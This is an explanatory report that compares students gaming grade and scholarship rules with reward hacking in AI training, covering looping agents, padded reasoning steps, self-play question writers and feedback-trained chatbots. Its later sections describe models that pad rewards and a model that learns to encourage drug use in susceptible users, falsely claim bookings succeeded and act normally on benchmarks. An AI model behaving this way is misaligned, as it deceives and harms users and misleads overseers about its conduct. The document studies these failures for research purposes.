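*Student Responses to Merit Scholarship Retention Rules* (2004) uses the records of more than 31,000 students who entered the university between 1989 and 1997. Students from other states serve as the comparison group because they couldn't get HOPE. The share of Georgia residents who completed a full load in their first year fell from 64.2% before the scholarship to 50.9% after it, while the share of non-residents fell from 63.5% to 58.8%. The residents' drop was 8.6 percentage points larger. With adjustments for sex, race,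 entry year and high school, the estimated effect of HOPE is a drop of 6 percentage points, or 9.3% of the residents' original rate.

The share of residents withdrawing from at least one course rose by 4.2 percentage points, or 16%. Residents completed almost one fewer credit in their first year, which adds up to about 3,100 courses over five years. The effects were larger after Georgia removed an income limit in 1995 and nearly every resident entered with the HOPE scholarship, which makes it more likely that the scholarship was the cause.

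The study also predicted each student's GPA from high-school results and other information, then estimated the effects separately for three groups. The table shows these effects in percentage points.

| Predicted first-year GPA | Enrolled in a full load | Withdrew from a course | Completed a full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.7 | −5.8 | +11.2 | −12.0 |
| 2.7 to 3.3 | −8.4 | +2.1 | −8.4 |
| 3.3 or above | +4.0 | −5.1 | +7.7 |

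Some of these estimates are imprecise, particularly the withdrawal figures for the two higher groups. The overall pattern is what one would expect from the rule, but the biggest reduction was among students predicted to fall well short of the threshold, rather than those close to it. These students were likely to lose the money at the first checkpoint, so they gained the most from delaying it. Students with a comfortable margin seem, if anything, to have taken more courses.

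Students who take fewer courses in their first year may still learn as much by graduation. When the study compares only the 1990 and 1995 entrants, the later group completed about 1.5 fewer credits in their first year because of HOPE and about 2 more in their second. Most of the catching up happened in the summer between the two years.

### Summer courses, mathematics and majors in Georgia

Between 1989 and 1992, first-year students' grades at the university averaged 2.89 in summer and 2.57 in autumn, even though those who took summer courses had slightly lower SAT scores. According to the 2004 study, HOPE increased the credits residents completed by 63% in their first summer and 44% in their second (46% in one passage in the body of the paper). Both increases were from a small base. The first-summer increase was 1.44 credits per student, less than a third of a typical five-credit course.

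High summer grades made a summer course an obvious choice for a student trying to reach 3.0. But HOPE also paid for summer courses on the same terms as the rest of the year, so some residents may have enrolled because summer school had become free. Others may have needed to replace a course they had dropped in spring. Summer grades may also have been higher because students took fewer courses at once, rather than because grading was easier.

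*The Effects of Merit-Based Financial Aid on Academic Choices in College*, Lee's 2004 dissertation, uses the same records to examine which courses students took. Its estimates are somewhat larger because they also account for high-school grades and test scores. Full-load completion fell by 11% and first-summer credits rose by 72%. In the first summer, residents took about 0.2 more credits in the humanities and 0.2 more in the social sciences, but no more in mathematics and science, where summer grades were lower. This supports the idea that they were seeking good grades, because free tuition alone would have made summer science courses more attractive too.

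Residents completed about 1.2 fewer credits of core mathematics and science over their first two years. The first-year decline was 0.63 credits, and about two-thirds of it came from students withdrawing from courses they had started. So the decline that year came more from students dropping hard courses that were going badly than from students choosing easy ones at the outset. Residents also completed fewer humanities credits in the first year, but they seem to have made those up in the second.

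HOPE had a small effect on students' choice of major. It made residents about 1.2 percentage points more likely to start out majoring in education. The share choosing business may have fallen by 1.7 points, though that estimate could be due to chance. Education majors had weaker high-school records than business majors but earned about the same GPA.

In Lee's comparison of 1990 and 1995 entrants, residents' first-year GPA rose by 0.13 points. Across all the years, the increase is only about 0.03 and isn't statistically significant. Lee warns that even the larger figure doesn't prove students made more effort, because withdrawals and easier courses also raise GPA. By 1995, residents' GPAs had a conspicuous peak at exactly 3.0, which could come from students working just hard enough to reach it or dropping courses that might have pulled them below it.

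### Duke and Williams

A website that ran at Duke University in 1998–99 gave a closer view of individual students comparing courses. The statistician Valen Johnson describes it in *The DUET Experiment*, a chapter of a book on grade inflation. Students who answered 38 questions about each of their recent courses could look up the average grade for any course from the previous five years. The site recorded each look-up without telling them, so Johnson could compare what students had seen with the courses they later took.

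Students were twice as likely to sign up for a course with an A− average as for one with a B average, according to the University of Michigan's *Grade inflation remedies needed, says book by U-M professor*. Cornell's figure of 18% per letter grade would imply an increase of only about 13% for the same gap. But the two studies measured different things. Johnson compared different courses, which vary in subject and workload as well as grades, among students who volunteered. Bar and Zussman compared each course with its own past across the whole student body, including students who never visited the medians website.

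Only 29% of eligible students at Duke took part. An overloaded server lost many surveys, and other students had lost their passwords. Many mathematics professors wanted their courses removed from the site, and Johnson thinks most of the department's opposition came from fear of losing students. A dean ended the experiment after two rounds. Johnson says the early end seriously hurt the enrolment analysis in particular, and he tried to make up for this with a later email survey.

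An older, smaller study, Sabot and Wakeman-Linn's *Grade Inflation and Course Choice* (1991), followed 376 Williams College students in 1985–86 and found that those who got a lower grade in a department were less likely to take a second course there. Sabot and Wakeman-Linn argue that many universities had split into low-grading departments, such as economics, chemistry and mathematics, and high-grading ones, such as English, art and psychology. Grades were therefore steering students away from mathematics and science when the universities wanted more of them to study those subjects.

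### Fit, workload and jobs

Students can also learn something useful from a low grade. Someone who gets a C in chemistry and an A in English may reasonably conclude that English suits them better. *The Implications of Grading Policies for Student Course Choice*, Sabot and Wakeman-Linn's working paper on the Williams data, reports that grades still had a strong influence on course choice after accounting for what students learned about their relative strengths.

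In a later natural experiment, an economics department at a large university started giving higher grades in its introductory courses. *Ahead of the Curve* (Owen, 2021) compared students who had performed equally well but received different letter grades. Those with the higher grade were 2.6 percentage points more likely to take the next course. The grade itself clearly mattered, but this still isn't quite evidence that students were chasing a GPA, because a student who got an A− instead of a B+ may have believed they were better at economics than they really were.

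The rival explanation that students choose courses by taste is weaker. At Cornell, a steady preference for a subject would affect a course's enrolment every year and so cancel out in the comparison. Students' choices also change when the consequences of a bad grade change. NBER's *The Influence of Grade Forgiveness on Students’ Course Choices* reports that enrolment in science and technology courses rose 9.5% under a policy that forgave low grades when students repeated a course. *Making the Letter Grade* found that students temporarily shifted towards strictly graded science courses when pass/fail grading was compulsory.

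Workload is much harder to separate from lenient grading, as it was with the water courses at Peking University, because an instructor who makes a course easier may cut the reading and raise the grades in the same year. One Cornell student told the student newspaper that they considered both the workload and the median grade before choosing. None of the enrolment studies can show how much each factor affected students' choices.

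Paid jobs seem unlikely to explain the lighter loads in Georgia. The scholarship reduced residents' need to earn money, so one would expect them to work less. The records contain no information about jobs, and some students may have worked to pay for things other than tuition. But for jobs to explain the pattern, changes in working hours would have had to follow the GPA cutoff closely, which would be an odd coincidence.

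### Learning and first place

None of these studies measured how much students learned. The Cornell researchers had each student's courses and grades, but no common test to show whether another course would have taught that student more. A Georgia freshman who dropped calculus may have learned more from their remaining courses as a result.

The closest thing to an estimate of the cost to students is a comparison of earnings. Lee cites a survey of 7,970 graduates of the University of Texas at Austin, in which business majors earned 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as education majors, even after adjustments for background, college grades and working hours. If HOPE pushed a student from business into education, that student may have earned much less as a result. But the comparison provides little evidence about what the student learned, and it would apply to only about one student in eighty.

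There is even less evidence about students competing for first place. HOPE pays the same to everyone at or above 3.0, so it gives a student with a 3.95 no reason to look for another easy A. Cornell's rankings of its graduates are more relevant, but Bar and Zussman report how far economics majors moved in rank on average, which doesn't show whether anyone near the top changed places. Their SAT results suggest that able students were less interested in lenient courses than their classmates. But the highest-scoring group included everyone above 1,490, about a fifth of an average class, so the few who cared whether they graduated first or second could have behaved quite differently without affecting the result.

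## How AI systems pad rewards that add up

At New Albany High School, where rank depends on total grade points, almost any extra course raises a student's score. Reinforcement learning often uses a total too. An agent, a system that acts one step at a time, receives small rewards along the way, and training favours whatever behaviour produces the largest sum. If the agent can collect some of those rewards repeatedly, it may score higher by doing so than by finishing the task.

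### When a loop pays more than finishing

Researchers call the total an agent's return. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition, which amounts to

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the tenth reward counts for 39% of its full value.

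Suppose an agent can earn b at every step by going round in a loop for ever, or it can reach the finish on step n and earn a single prize P. The loop is worth b/(1 − γ) and the finish is worth γⁿ⁻¹P, so the loop pays more if

b / (1 − γ) > γⁿ⁻¹P.

Suppose an agent can either circle a loop that gives 1 point per step or collect a prize of 100 points for finishing, which takes ten steps. With γ at 0.9, the loop is worth 10 and the prize 38.7, so the agent should finish. With γ at 0.99, the loop is worth 100 and the prize 91.4, so the agent should keep circling. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the second agent gives more weight to the distant future, when the loop is still giving points.

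With γ at 1, every reward counts in full, so the time limit determines whether the loop earns more reward. In this example, it does if the agent has more than 100 steps. Yang and colleagues note that γ is commonly 1 for language models, since a piece of text always ends. Total grade points work the same way, because a first-year course counts as much as a final-year one. New Albany's cap of seven classes a semester acts like a time limit.

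### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

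Adding rewards like this is called reward shaping. Designers do it because an untrained agent may never reach a distant goal by chance, and a reward given only at the goal would then have no effect on training. Parr (2024) warns of a similar problem in the lecture slides *Shaping*. A robot footballer that gets an extra reward for reaching the ball may "vibrate" against it, touching it continually, and never try to score.

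The boat that circled instead of racing was in a video game called CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent steering it found a lagoon with three scoring targets that reappeared after each hit, and it timed its circles to hit them just as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI also reports that the agent could not have scored as high by completing the course normally.

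Randløv and Alstrøm added a flawed reward to a task with a clear goal. In CoastRunners, the agent's only reward was flawed, which makes the problem harder to fix.

### Extra rewards that cancel round a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping reward that never makes looping worthwhile. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra reward of

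F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen's slides illustrate this with a bicycle that moves along a short row of positions. Every move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal from the last position pays 100. To encourage progress, a designer could add 3 points for each move forward. Alternatively, the designer could give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, the two schemes give these rewards:

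| Move | Original reward | With a forward bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One position back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Round trip | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the forward bonus, each round trip earns a point, so the bicycle can always raise its total by going back and forth longer. If the designer uses potentials instead, the bicycle loses on the way back the 3 points it gained on the way out. The round trip then lowers its total by 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

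This works for loops of any length. A trip from A to B to C and back to A adds

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

On any route to the goal, the shaping rewards add up to the goal's potential minus the starting position's, because the potentials in between cancel. That total is the same for every route, so it can't change which route is best. Discounting makes the algebra longer, but the middle terms still cancel. In Klassen's version of the result, shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount, so the near-best policies also keep their order.

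Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the task. Parr says everybody changed how they did shaping after this paper.

The theorem guarantees only that shaping won't change which policy is best under the original reward. It would not have helped with the boat, because circling was already the better policy under the game's own scoring. Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can also slow learning.

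A school would be doing something similar if it ranked students by the level they had reached in each subject. A second beginners' Spanish course would then not raise the rank of a student who had already passed the first.

### Scoring each step of an answer

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem. The simplest reward checks only the final answer, so an attempt with one mistake in the last line scores zero, the same as nonsense. A process reward model gives more detailed feedback by scoring each step.

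Checking only the answer can also reward bad reasoning. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, asked a small reasoning model questions about news articles. About 67% of its answers were faithful to the article, but every sentence of its reasoning was also faithful in only 6% of cases. Some of the unfaithful sentences were harmless asides, but even the reasoning that mattered most to the answer was fully faithful in only 39% of cases.

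*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process reward models, which score each step, as harder to hack than models that score only the final answer. That may be true when both scores come from a learned model, but step scores allow padding in a way that a single score for the answer does not. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that training on step scores could produce nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps.

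*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests using the fraction of valid steps so far as a potential here. This preserves the best policy only if every finished answer ends with the same potential, such as zero. If the training code leaves the final fraction in place instead, the model can gain from padding, even though the formula looks like the one in the theorem. For example, an answer with three valid steps out of four has a potential of 0.75, and adding four trivial but valid steps would raise it to 0.875.

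### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

Suppose a process reward model scores the three steps of a solution 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The language model then adds five empty steps, such as restatements of the problem, and each gets 0.9.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three original steps | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| With five empty steps | 6.7 | 0.84 | 0.6 |

The sum triples, and the average rises too, for the same reason an easy A raises a 3.8 GPA. Only the minimum stays the same, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it.

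In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the sum and the minimum in training. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of individual reasoning steps that people had marked for correctness. They then used its scores to train three versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Each version wrote eight attempts at each problem.

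The usual rule credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The alternative gives the worst step's score to every step up to and including the worst one, and nothing to the steps after that.

A real nine-step attempt that went wrong shows the difference between summing and the minimum rule. The first three steps discussed how to approach the problem, and the other six tried to solve it. With summing, the first three steps had credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solving steps had negative credits. Training on these credits would make the model more likely to discuss the problem and less likely to try to solve it. With the minimum rule, all nine steps had slightly negative credits, and the first incorrect step had the lowest, −0.32.

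In the main experiments, summing rewards made training collapse at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5 before this training. Cheng and colleagues describe one typical failure as "only thinking, not solving". The model kept the parts that scored well and left out the parts that might score badly, which differs slightly from adding empty steps. The Peking University students did much the same when they filled their timetables with water courses and avoided mathematics.

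Training with the minimum rule stayed stable for more than 200 steps. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the best saved version from each run:

| Reward | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Step scores, minimum rule | 49.3 |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, plus checked answers for a tenth of problems | 53.3 |

The paper gives an average of 49.3 for step scores alone, but the five results it lists average 48.3, the same as for checked answers. Most of the lead in the last row comes from one test, on which the mixed reward scored 82.5 and the other two each scored 60. The gain in speed looks more dependable. On a separate measure, training with step scores matched the accuracy of training with checked answers in about 30% as many training steps.

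The minimum rule did not solve the problem permanently. In the run that used only step scores, the model's reward was still rising at training step 270 while its share of correct answers fell sharply. It had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the process reward model, which reads from left to right and so scores a step without information about whether anything follows it. The minimum rule may also have contributed, because a reply with only one harmless step has no weak step to lower its score.

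The version they used in training also only approximates the minimum, using a weighted sum that gives low scores much more weight than high ones. With their settings, adding the five empty steps to the example above would still raise its reward slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68.

Padding took a cruder form in another run, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards while still checking some of the answers. At training step 361, long and highly repetitive attempts began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five steps. They tried giving no reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

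### Correct sentences and matching criticisms

More recent experiments have found padding even when every rewarded item is accurate. When the final answer was correct, Nie and colleagues gave each sentence of reasoning +1 if it was faithful to the source text and −1 if it wasn't. The model could collect this reward with true sentences that added nothing, so the researchers penalized sentences that brought no new information.

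Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, met the same problem when training models to compare two responses and explain which is better. In their tests, even strong models often chose the right response for poor reasons, so the researchers also rewarded explanations that matched a human's criticisms. When they measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model mentions, the trained models wrote far too many criticisms and later repeated identical ones.

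The arithmetic is close to that of credit-padding. Suppose a human makes two criticisms and the model makes two, one of which matches. The model's recall is 50%. If it lists ten criticisms, including both of the human's, its recall rises to 100%, although the other eight are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues instead used F1, which also accounts for the share of the model's criticisms that match. In this example, padding lowers F1 from 0.50 to 0.33.

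Both groups count these extra rewards only when the final answer or choice is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) also uses such a check to control step rewards, on the grounds that a policy trained directly on a process reward model can exploit the reward model's systematic errors. The check prevents a model from earning step rewards for wrong answers, but it doesn't by itself stop the model from padding right ones, so Nie and colleagues still needed their penalty.

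Totals can also hide problems when the parts measure different qualities. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the common practice of combining several scores into one weighted total. If accuracy and clarity count equally, an answer with 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for clarity gets the same total as one with 0.5 for each. Training rewards both answers equally, so it may mainly improve whichever quality is easier to improve. A student's grade average has the same weakness, since an A in film appreciation can make up for a C in chemistry.

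### The boat race as a text game

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several problems of this kind into small games on a grid. In each game the agent receives a reward, and some games also have a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. One of these, Boat Race, is a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track.

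In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted these games for language models, drawing the grid in text characters and allowing at most 50 moves. The table gives average results for Boat Race, where completing laps should produce a hidden score of about 45 to 50. The last two rows are for a smaller model that they trained on the visible reward.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
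|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | about 22 | about 0 |

In one episode, GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, even after noting in its reasoning that it was doing so. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the evidence for that is weak, and it seems more likely that the model was stuck. The prompt showed the grid, the available moves and the model's recent history, but no rewards, so the model had no score to exploit. Moving back and forth also earned less visible reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking got by completing laps.

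The training results are much closer to the bicycle and the boat. Qwen2.5-7B learned to step on and off a single arrow tile, and its visible reward rose by about 46 points. A version with twice as many parameters (14 billion) learned the same trick and ended with about the same visible and hidden scores, although Çağatan and Zhao stopped that run early to save money. The hidden score improved during training, from −23 to about 0 for the smaller model, but for both models it ended far below what an agent that completed laps would get.

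Unlike the CoastRunners boat, these models could have earned at least as much by racing as they did by looping. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of about 24 by completing laps, slightly more than the trained models earned from their loop. Çağatan and Zhao say the trained models never tried a full lap during training, so training had no successful lap to reinforce. Training can therefore reinforce a loop that doesn't earn the highest reward, as long as the loop earns a high reward and is easy to find.

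They also rewarded randomness in the model's choice of words to make it explore more during training. A small bonus made no difference in Boat Race, and a larger one made the model incoherent. On other games in the set, they tested remedies such as more detailed credit for individual moves and prompts that encouraged exploration. Those didn't work either, but the results don't show whether they would have helped in Boat Race.

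### Extra courses and empty steps

Padding raises a sum of step scores the same way it raises a total of quality points. A reasoning step that scores 0.6 adds 0.6 even if every other step scored higher, just as a C adds to the total of a student whose other grades are all A's. The total goes up whether or not the extra step or course achieved anything.

Additions that raise a reward are sometimes useful in themselves. The Parma student who raised her quality points through independent study may have learned a good deal from it, whereas another circle of the lagoon brought the boat no closer to finishing. Cheng and colleagues note that going back over a solution and checking it can also improve a model's reasoning, so a longer answer is not necessarily padded.

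An extra course takes up a student's evenings for months, which limits how many anyone can add, whereas a language model can add sentences with very little effort until it reaches its length limit, which was 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A student who pads a transcript also usually has to pass the courses required for graduation, while the boat never finished the race.

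Researchers can also recognise padding more easily in AI training than among students. Cheng and colleagues knew the correct answers to their problems, so they could see the model's reward rise while its mathematics got worse. The studies of Cornell and Georgia had no comparable measure of learning.

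## Whether AI systems can choose easier tasks

Students and language models can both pad a score by adding things to it, but choosing easier work requires some control over which tasks they get. Cornell's students could move to courses with high medians because the university let them choose from a catalogue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer assembles the tasks and the training program draws from them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up for language models, in which every attempt starts with a question sampled from a set and the model chooses only the text that follows. The model is like a student taking an exam in which every question is compulsory. Developers have more of a student's freedom, since they can choose which model to submit to a public ranking.

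### Four attempts at one task

Even if a model received more easy tasks, one of the most common training methods would give it no credit for them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same question. Each answer usually earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

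The arithmetic is easier to follow in versions that skip the division. If the model answers an easy question correctly four times out of four, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If it answers a harder question correctly once in four attempts, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. The model receives four times as much reward on the easy question but learns nothing from it, just as it learns nothing from a question it gets wrong every time.

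An easy A, by contrast, raises a 3.8 GPA no matter what grade the student would have got on a second try. To imitate GRPO, a registrar would have to subtract from each grade the average that the same student would earn by repeating the course many times. The adjusted ranking of Cornell's economics graduates made a similar correction, but it compared students with their classmates instead of with themselves.

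A model learns from an easy question unless every answer in the group gets the same reward. If it answers correctly nine times in ten, about a third of groups of four answers will contain at least one mistake, and training then pushes the model away from the mistakes. If the reward also includes points for style or for individual steps, correct answers can get different scores, and the model can learn to pad its answers to easy questions too.

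Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages:

| Right answers out of four | Advantages without division (right / wrong) | Advantages with division (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 2 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does to the whole update. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is

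σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The update is the difference between the average change that would make the right answers more likely and the average change that would make the wrong answers more likely, multiplied by σ if the program divides by σ and by σ² if it doesn't. In a group of eight, σ is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 for seven right answers. The group with seven right answers therefore counts for 66% as much as the evenly split group with division, and 44% as much without it.

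The division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Their version of the method, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that division raises the most extreme problems' share of training from 13.9% to 24.7%. Because the extra weight goes to very hard problems as well as very easy ones, and the model doesn't choose which problems it gets, this isn't a preference for easy work.

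Developers have their own reason to avoid easy questions, because answers to a question waste computing time if they all get the same reward. On the same problems, about 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the share of questions with only correct answers grows as the model improves. A method called DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

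GRPO removes the benefit of easy tasks only when somebody else chooses the task before the attempts begin, so that it compares attempts at the same task. Suppose instead that the prompt lets the model solve either an easy problem or a hard one. Two attempts pick the easy problem and succeed, and two pick the hard one and fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the attempts at the easy problem get +0.5 and the others get −0.5. Training then favours choosing the easy problem, just as a GPA favours choosing easy courses.

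### Models that write their own problems

Some training methods let a model influence its tasks by having it write them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model acts as both proposer and solver. It writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output from a given input, and tries to solve them. The system runs the code to check that each puzzle works and to find the correct answer.

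If the proposer earned a point whenever the solver succeeded, it would have every reason to write trivial puzzles. Zhao and colleagues instead give each role its own reward. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer gets

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

R-Zero, from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, uses two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. It has no answer key. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger gets

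reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The two formulas give these rewards before any penalties:

| Share of the solver's answers counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's formula gives the highest reward to tasks of moderate difficulty, where right and wrong answers split evenly. GRPO also makes its largest update on these tasks. Zhao and colleagues say that they too reward moderate difficulty most, but their formula gives the highest reward to puzzles that the solver almost never gets right. Neither formula rewards easy tasks, the equivalent of easy courses.

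The questions in R-Zero got harder over the first three rounds of training. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and graded answers against GPT-4o's. The solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. Training on R-Zero's questions also helped at first. A four-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to about 49, compared with 45 when the challenger was untrained.

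But the solver's most common answer, which was treated as correct, became less reliable. It matched GPT-4o's answer for 79% of the questions in the first round and 63% in the third. In the fourth round, the model's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 46.5. A much smaller model had started to decline after the first round. Errors in these answers probably contributed to both declines, although Huang and colleagues describe them only as a potential bottleneck.

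The reward itself may encourage defective questions. A solver's answers can split because a question is hard or because it is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, partly to remove badly written ones. Without this filter, the model's average on tests of general reasoning dropped from 31.2 to 26.7. But an ambiguous question that splits the solver five to five would still pass the filter and earn the highest reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar criticism of using R-Zero's formula to teach models to use tools. The formula measures how confused the solver is, which is a poor guide to whether a problem requires a tool.

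In the extreme case, the challenger can ask questions that split the solver's answers evenly however good the solver becomes, such as asking it to guess a coin toss. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) calls asking such questions a dominant strategy for the challenger. The challenger would earn the full reward indefinitely, and the solver would have nothing to learn. Tying questions to outside material is a partial remedy. In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger takes each question and its answer from a document that the solver can't see, so the answer key doesn't depend on a vote.

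The one report of a drift towards trivial questions comes from *SPELL* (2025), in which one role writes questions about long documents and another answers them. In early experiments, the questioner tended to repeat similar, trivial questions about the same document, which raised the answering role's success rate. The researchers responded by showing the questioner what the model had recently answered correctly and asking for new, harder questions. The drift is quite like a student filling a timetable with easy courses, but this is a brief account of exploratory work and doesn't establish how often it happens. *D²Evo* (2026) tries to keep questions from becoming either trivial or unsolvable by giving the questioner real problems of medium difficulty as examples, which shows that its designers considered both a serious risk.

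### Users who are easier to predict or please

A deployed system may be able to change the people whose reactions determine its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news service scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by improving its predictions, but also by driving away unpredictable users or making the remaining ones more predictable. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

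They tested whether learning algorithms would exploit such a shift even when the designer had tried to prevent it. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth a point more. The designers set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward should count and the agent should defect. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to make its next task easier.

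Simple learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. The result often changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate ended up in better situations, so they scored higher and were copied. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

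They then built a toy news recommender in which showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both its audience and their interests changed faster. By the end, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are on a real news site. But it shows that a system can end up with an easier audience without planning to, because selection favours whatever raised the score.

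In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings: therapy, booking travel or tickets, advice about risky actions, and political questions. The model had already been through safety training, and its behavior was almost entirely acceptable at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users in the therapy setting who wanted to take drugs or act violently to do so, because those users rewarded agreement.

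In a further therapy experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions contained clues that they were the ones who would. Even when these users made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to give them harmful advice and to behave normally with everyone else. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

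The model had no influence over which users it met, so this isn't quite choosing an easier task. It is more like a student working out which of their assigned teachers will give marks for flattery. The model came closer to changing the task in the advice setting, where it could persuade a hesitant user to do something harmful. The simulation often gave the user a good experience afterwards, which improved later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

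The booking conversations contain the closest parallel to dropping a difficult course. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. A user who no longer wants a flight is easier to satisfy than one whose flight the model has failed to book. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the model stopped lying but talked users out of booking instead.

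When the researchers asked a therapy model to reason before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and gave little sign that it was thinking about ratings. Its explanations may not reflect what produced the behaviour. The experiments involved no real users, although the same problems appeared in a second family of models, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

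### Declining hard questions

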